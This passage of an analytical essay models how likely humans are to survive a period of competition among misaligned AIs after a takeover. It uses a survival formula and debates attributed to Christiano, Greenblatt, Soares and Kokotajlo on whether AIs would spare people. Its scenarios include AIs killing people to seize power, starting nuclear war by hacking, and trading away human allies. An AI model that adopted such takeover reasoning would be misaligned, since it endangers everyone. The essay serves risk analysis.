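S = exp(−hT)·q.

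Here S is the chance that humans survive and T is the length of the competitive window in months. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per month of a disaster that wipes out humanity, if none has happened yet. The term exp(−hT) is the chance that humans survive the window, and q is the chance that the AIs spare humans after the settlement.

If h is 0.05 a month and the competition lasts a year, humans have a 55% chance of surviving the window. If h is 0.5 but the AIs settle after one month, the chance is 61%. The shorter struggle is ten times as dangerous per month, yet humans are slightly more likely to survive it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured h, but they show why a forecast of a quick settlement isn't reassuring by itself. The settlement might be quick because the AIs fight all-out.

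A longer window can still be better for humans if it raises q enough. With h at 0.05, extending the competition from one year to two cuts the chance of getting through it from 55% to 30%. To make up for that, q would have to be 1.8 times as high, for example 73% instead of 40%. If q was already above 55%, no increase would be enough, because q can't exceed 100%.

### When the danger rises or falls

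The formula uses the same hazard for every month, but the hazard would probably change over time. A war of first strikes would be most dangerous at the start, while industrial growth would be almost harmless at first and much more dangerous after several doublings. When the hazard changes, the total hazard over the window replaces hT. The table shows the chance of surviving the window in three made-up cases.

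| How the monthly hazard changes | Window of 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.3 and halves every month | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| Stays at 0.1 | 74% | 55% | 41% |
| Starts at 0.01 and doubles every month | 90% | 40% | Less than 0.1% |

In the top row, people who survive the first three months face little further danger from the competition, even if it lasts for decades. In the bottom row, survival depends almost entirely on whether the AIs settle within the first few months. The length of the window therefore matters much more to someone who expects factories to kill people than to someone who expects an opening attack to.

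### What it costs an AI to spare humans

The value of q depends on how much an AI would lose by letting people live, and on whether it cares enough to accept that loss. Christiano expected that sparing humans would delay industry by perhaps a month, and guessed that killing them would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give similar figures. He thought keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If they instead scanned people's brains and ran them as software, the loss might be nearer a trillionth. In a later discussion, he estimated that leaving the Earth intact and building more in space would cause a delay of under three years, and probably under one.

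A short delay would lose an AI only a tiny fraction of the resources in space because those resources will last so long. If, for example, the resources it can still reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion of them.

Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on minor goals such as preserving the environment or treating fictional characters well. He thought AIs might well have minor goals too, and that one could be the survival of the people who built them.

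Soares doubted this. He and Christiano argued at length about whether an AI would be even slightly kind, meaning it would use a tiny part of its resources to give weaker creatures what they want. Christiano pointed out that humans, the one intelligent species we can observe, care a little about the wishes of creatures that have no power over them, such as cows. He thought it would be strange to feel sure that AIs will care a million times less, especially since developers train them to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind.

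Soares replied that an AI could care about what a weaker creature wants in many ways, most of which would not leave humans alive and well. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that they ruined themselves, or replace people with creatures that were easier to please. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit itself, instead of killing them. It is debatable whether that counts as survival.

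Another critic thought that an AI with a small preference for human survival might still devote no resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the fruit bowl with apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a universe with humans might still prefer one more galaxy, and a billionth of everything it could reach might well be a galaxy.

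Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI will give up a small part of what it has to avoid killing people. He said that even most people who try to do the most good overall wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His answer makes the estimate of q depend on both the type and the strength of an AI's motive, and nobody knows how to predict either from the way developers train AIs.

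### What a rival adds to the cost

An AI gives up this little by sparing humans only if no rival can take advantage of the delay. Suppose two AIs each hold half of all resources, and one stops growing for a month to protect people while the other continues. If resources double every month, the rival ends the month with twice as much, and the paused AI's share falls from 50% to about 33%. If resources double only once a year, its share falls to 48.6%. Both figures assume, as in the earlier example of an industrial race, that each AI's final share is proportional to its resources.

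With monthly doubling, the AI that pauses loses a sixth of everything, more than a hundred million times the billionth it might have lost without a rival. Even with yearly doubling, the loss is more than ten million times that billionth. These figures illustrate Christiano's point about relative advantage.

An AI would need to care about people a great deal to accept such a loss. Greenblatt called an AI's motivation large if the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to keep humans alive. Such an AI would readily spare people if it had no rival. But if it paused while competing with an equal rival, it would lose a thousandth of its share in about two hours if resources doubled monthly, or in about a day if they doubled yearly.

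An AI that pauses its growth loses a somewhat larger fraction of its share of resources when it has more rivals. If ten equal AIs doubled their resources every month, one that paused for a month would fall from 10% to about 5.3% of the total. It would lose nearly half its share, compared with a third if there were only two AIs.

How much an AI would lose by pausing depends heavily on how final shares are decided. Two AIs that could destroy each other many times over might agree on equal shares even if one had more factories, and then a month's pause would lose either of them very little. Either way, the loss falls back to a billionth or less once the AIs have reached a settlement. An AI that cared slightly about humans could therefore let billions die during the competition and then protect the survivors.

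For AIs of this kind, a short window would help humans a great deal. The earlier estimate was that industry doubling every month would overheat the Earth in about nine months. If the AIs settled their competition in the fourth month, the Earth would probably still be habitable, and they could keep it that way while giving up almost nothing.

### How Greenblatt estimated the deaths

Greenblatt's guess that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover is an average that includes about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counted extinction only if the takeover caused it within 300 years, though he imagined most deaths would come within a few years. He also counted people as dead if an AI turned them into software and they would object to this even after thinking it over.

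Most of the risk of extinction in his estimate comes from industrial growth. He thought it perhaps 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care a little about people, or others, such as aliens they expected to meet later, might pay them to do it. He gave about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because of an industrial race. He lowered this to 15% because some AIs, perhaps 30%, would have a large motive.

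Multiplying 85% by 85% gives a 72% chance that most people survive industrial growth. Greenblatt also accounted for the possibility that some AIs might not want to grow quickly, and put the chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of people at about 25% and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.

He added smaller risks from two other causes. An AI might want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because its training gave humans an odd importance in its goals. He gave this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. An AI might also need to kill people to seize and hold power. If industrial growth didn't cause extinction, he expected the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

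The extinction risks add up to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to about half.

These estimates cover takeovers by one AI as well as by several, so they don't measure how dangerous a period of competition would be. But his method gives a sense of how much a race could matter. If a race raised the chance that a small motive fails from 15% to 50%, the chance of mass death from industrial growth would roughly double, from 28% to 58%. These figures don't account for AIs that don't want to grow.

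The same numbers fit loosely into the survival formula if his 5% is the risk of extinction during the struggle and the 15% and 4% are the risk afterwards. Humans have a 95% chance of surviving the struggle and q is 81%, so S is about 77%. If the struggle lasted a year, h would be about 0.004 a month, roughly a twelfth of the rate in the one-year example above. At that rate, the struggle would have to last about four years to be as dangerous as the period after it. A fierce industrial race would change this comparison, because some of the deaths that Greenblatt attributed to industrial growth would happen during the struggle.

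Christiano's view has stayed close to these estimates. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) called it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover, or shortly afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, from September 2026, put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He warned that these figures express subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model. Multiplying the 15% by Greenblatt's 25% gives a risk of extinction of about 4% from a loss of control in those three years.

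### Objections to the estimates

The 85% chance of a small motive to spare people is the easiest number to dispute. One reader agreed with the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. He thought getting an AI to care about real people, rather than an imitation of them, would require alignment to succeed so well that the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. At 15%, the chance that industrial growth spares most people drops from 72% to about 13%.

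Greenblatt later said that roughly 60% of his confidence in a small motive came from trade and 40% from AIs that care for their own reasons. The trade part is harder to judge because it depends on whether aliens or other distant powers want humans to survive and can offer something in return. An AI that expected to sell humans later might keep them as stored brain scans, which many people would regard as death.

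Another critic thought that Greenblatt's average combined two very different outcomes. He argued that people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, and that the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat unless they stopped it early. He compared this to plane accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He thought few AIs would have just enough power and just enough restraint to kill half of humanity. He estimated that a takeover would kill around 89% of people in expectation.

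His argument also gives a reason to expect sudden changes in h. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low, and deaths can rise more than tenfold when these systems stop working. A war between AIs could destroy a large part of them even if neither side targeted people. Humans might then get through ten months of fighting fairly well and die in the eleventh because these systems had failed.

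Greenblatt claims that mass deaths become more likely as the number of rogue AIs grows. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of benefiting from mass deaths, the chance that at least one of ten did would be 40%. A critic replied that the risk depends instead on how powerful the leading AI is. Almost any AI too weak to ignore humanity would gain by wiping it out, the critic argued, because people could launch missiles at the AI, sabotage it or build a competitor.

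Greenblatt doubted that mass killing is so often useful. He pointed out that in *AI 2027*, killing many people early would have made the outcome less certain and might have provoked a stronger response, and that by the end the AI was so secure that it hardly needed to. An AI could do better by gaining control gradually. That approach makes sense for an AI with no rival, but waiting is riskier for one that expects another AI to strike first.

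A third participant in the discussion worried about nuclear weapons for this reason. An AI could start a nuclear war by hacking or faking orders, then rebuild with whatever robots and factories were left. This reckless plan looks better to an AI that fears a rival may act soon. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and noted that human coups usually kill a much smaller share of a country's people. Critics answered that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule over.

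All these figures are guesses. Greenblatt described his notes as "pretty low-effort" and the subject as very speculative, and one reader wondered whether anyone knows enough to give numbers. The figures are more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting how many people would live.

### If the winner is indifferent

If the eventual winner doesn't care about humans, and nobody gives it anything in return for sparing them, q is close to zero. S is then also close to zero, whether the competition lasts a day or a century, because people who survive the fighting die when the winner takes over the Earth's land, energy and atmosphere.

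A small q also shrinks the effect of any change in the window's length. With h at 0.05, shortening the competition from a year to a month raises the chance of survival from 38% to 67% if q is 70%. If q is 1%, the same change raises it from 0.55% to 0.95%. Soares and Christiano's disagreement about kindness makes a bigger difference to whether anyone lives than their disagreement about the length of the fighting.

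A long competition could be worse for humans than a short one if the winner might spare them. But if the winner were certain to kill everyone, a longer competition would give the people alive at the time longer to live. At a hazard of 0.05 a month, they could expect to live about nine more months if the competition lasted a year, and less than one month if it lasted a month.

How the competition ends could matter as much as how long it lasts. In a discussion of his notes, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at roughly 50%. That is the chance for the winner if one AI defeats all the others, but if two AIs with independent motives make a deal, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of them is slightly kind and could ask for human survival as part of the terms.

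A negotiated settlement gives a kind AI a chance to save people even if it is the weaker side, so humans might do better after a year of talks that end in a treaty than after a month of fighting that ends in conquest. However, an AI that actively wanted people dead could ask for that in the same talks.

### Time to respond

People might use a longer window to reduce the hazard or improve their chances after the settlement. They could store food, build shelters and repair power grids. They might also find and disconnect some of the AIs' chips, or build an AI that is on their side. Greenblatt thought such measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they couldn't prevent an eventual takeover.

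An extra month helps only if it raises q by a larger fraction than h, the chance of dying in that month. If q is 50% and h is 5%, the month has to add more than about 2.5 percentage points to q. Early preparations might add that much, because a world with no shelters gains a lot from the first few. The thirtieth month seems unlikely to add as much, unless people are close to a working AI of their own.

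Human efforts could also make the AIs more dangerous. An AI may leave people alone while they are harmless, but attack if they try to cut its power or build a rival system. After a settlement, the AIs would have less to fear. One participant in the debate with Soares pointed out that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with the people, and far less than a trillionth of the AIs' resources. Guarding people would be harder during the competition, because a rival AI could give them chips, weapons or information.

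Humans' ability to respond protects them only if it is strong enough to deter an attack or stays hidden until they can use it. For example, a badly defended laboratory six months from building a friendly superintelligence would be an obvious target for every misaligned AI that knew about it.

### How long people would be useful

Greenblatt's point that an AI might need human allies for a while applies mainly early in the competition, when people would probably still command most armies and do most of the physical work in mines, power stations and ports. An AI that killed them would lose their labour, and one that treated them well might win some of them over from a rival.

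But this advantage shrinks as the AIs build robots. Suppose robots can do 1% as much physical work as people when the competition starts, and their capacity doubles every month. The robots catch up with people in less than seven months. After a year they can do about 41 times as much as people, who then do only about 2% of the work. If robot capacity doubles every year instead, people still do more than half of the work for over six years.

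Human influence therefore depends on how long the window lasts compared with the time it takes to replace human workers. In the fast case, a six-month competition could end while people still did about 60% of the work, when a strike by miners or a mutiny in an army could make an AI lose the war. A three-year competition would end long after people had lost that influence. In the slow case, people would still do more than 90% of the work after three years.

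People would do best to bargain early, while the AIs still needed them. They would face a commitment problem, because an AI could break its promises once it had enough robots, and people would have trouble checking anything it built to enforce them. They might be safer asking for direct control of assets such as weapons or power plants, though an AI with better weapons could take those back later.

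### Rival empires and their local allies

Kokotajlo used colonial history to argue that divisions among AIs would not save humans. European powers fought each other constantly, but they still divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves with relatively little fighting over it. He imagined a Native American arguing that his people could sign treaties, join alliances and rely on the balance of power, since whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans would protect them too. Kokotajlo thought this prediction would have been "disastrously wrong".

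He expected rival AIs to leave people out of their deals, as the European powers often left out their local allies.

In North America, rivalry between stronger powers gave Native Americans bargaining power, but only while it lasted. Britain and France each courted Native allies while they fought over the continent. After France gave up its mainland territory there in 1763, its former allies could no longer play one empire off against the other. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it gave up land where its own Native allies lived, and the treaty didn't mention them, even though they had helped Britain in the war.

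This supports the idea that a longer window would give people bargaining power, but it also suggests they might not keep it. An alliance with one AI might protect a city for years, but the AI could then trade the city away in the final negotiations, because by then it would have more to gain from its rival than from the people living there.

The comparison is weaker as evidence about extinction. Colonized peoples lost land, power and often many lives, but many survived as peoples. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared an AI takeover with sets of past events it might resemble. In that exercise, which he called rough and non-academic, AI's expected degree of control over the world was much higher than the odds of human extinction.

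Some of the reasons colonized peoples survived may not apply to humans under AIs. Colonists often wanted workers, taxpayers and trading partners, and they needed the same air, water and farmland as everyone else. Machines could keep running in a climate that killed every human, so even AIs that were not hostile might make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

Kokotajlo also suggested, with much less confidence, that wars between AIs could be gentler than human ones. He thought conflicts between better-organized societies might have become less brutal over time. AIs might fight mainly through manoeuvre, propaganda and hacking, and a side that saw it was beaten might surrender at once and keep a smaller share of the future. In such a war, h could be very low. But the losing AI would get its share because it could still do damage by fighting on, and people could demand a share only if they were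 still dangerous when the AIs made their deal.
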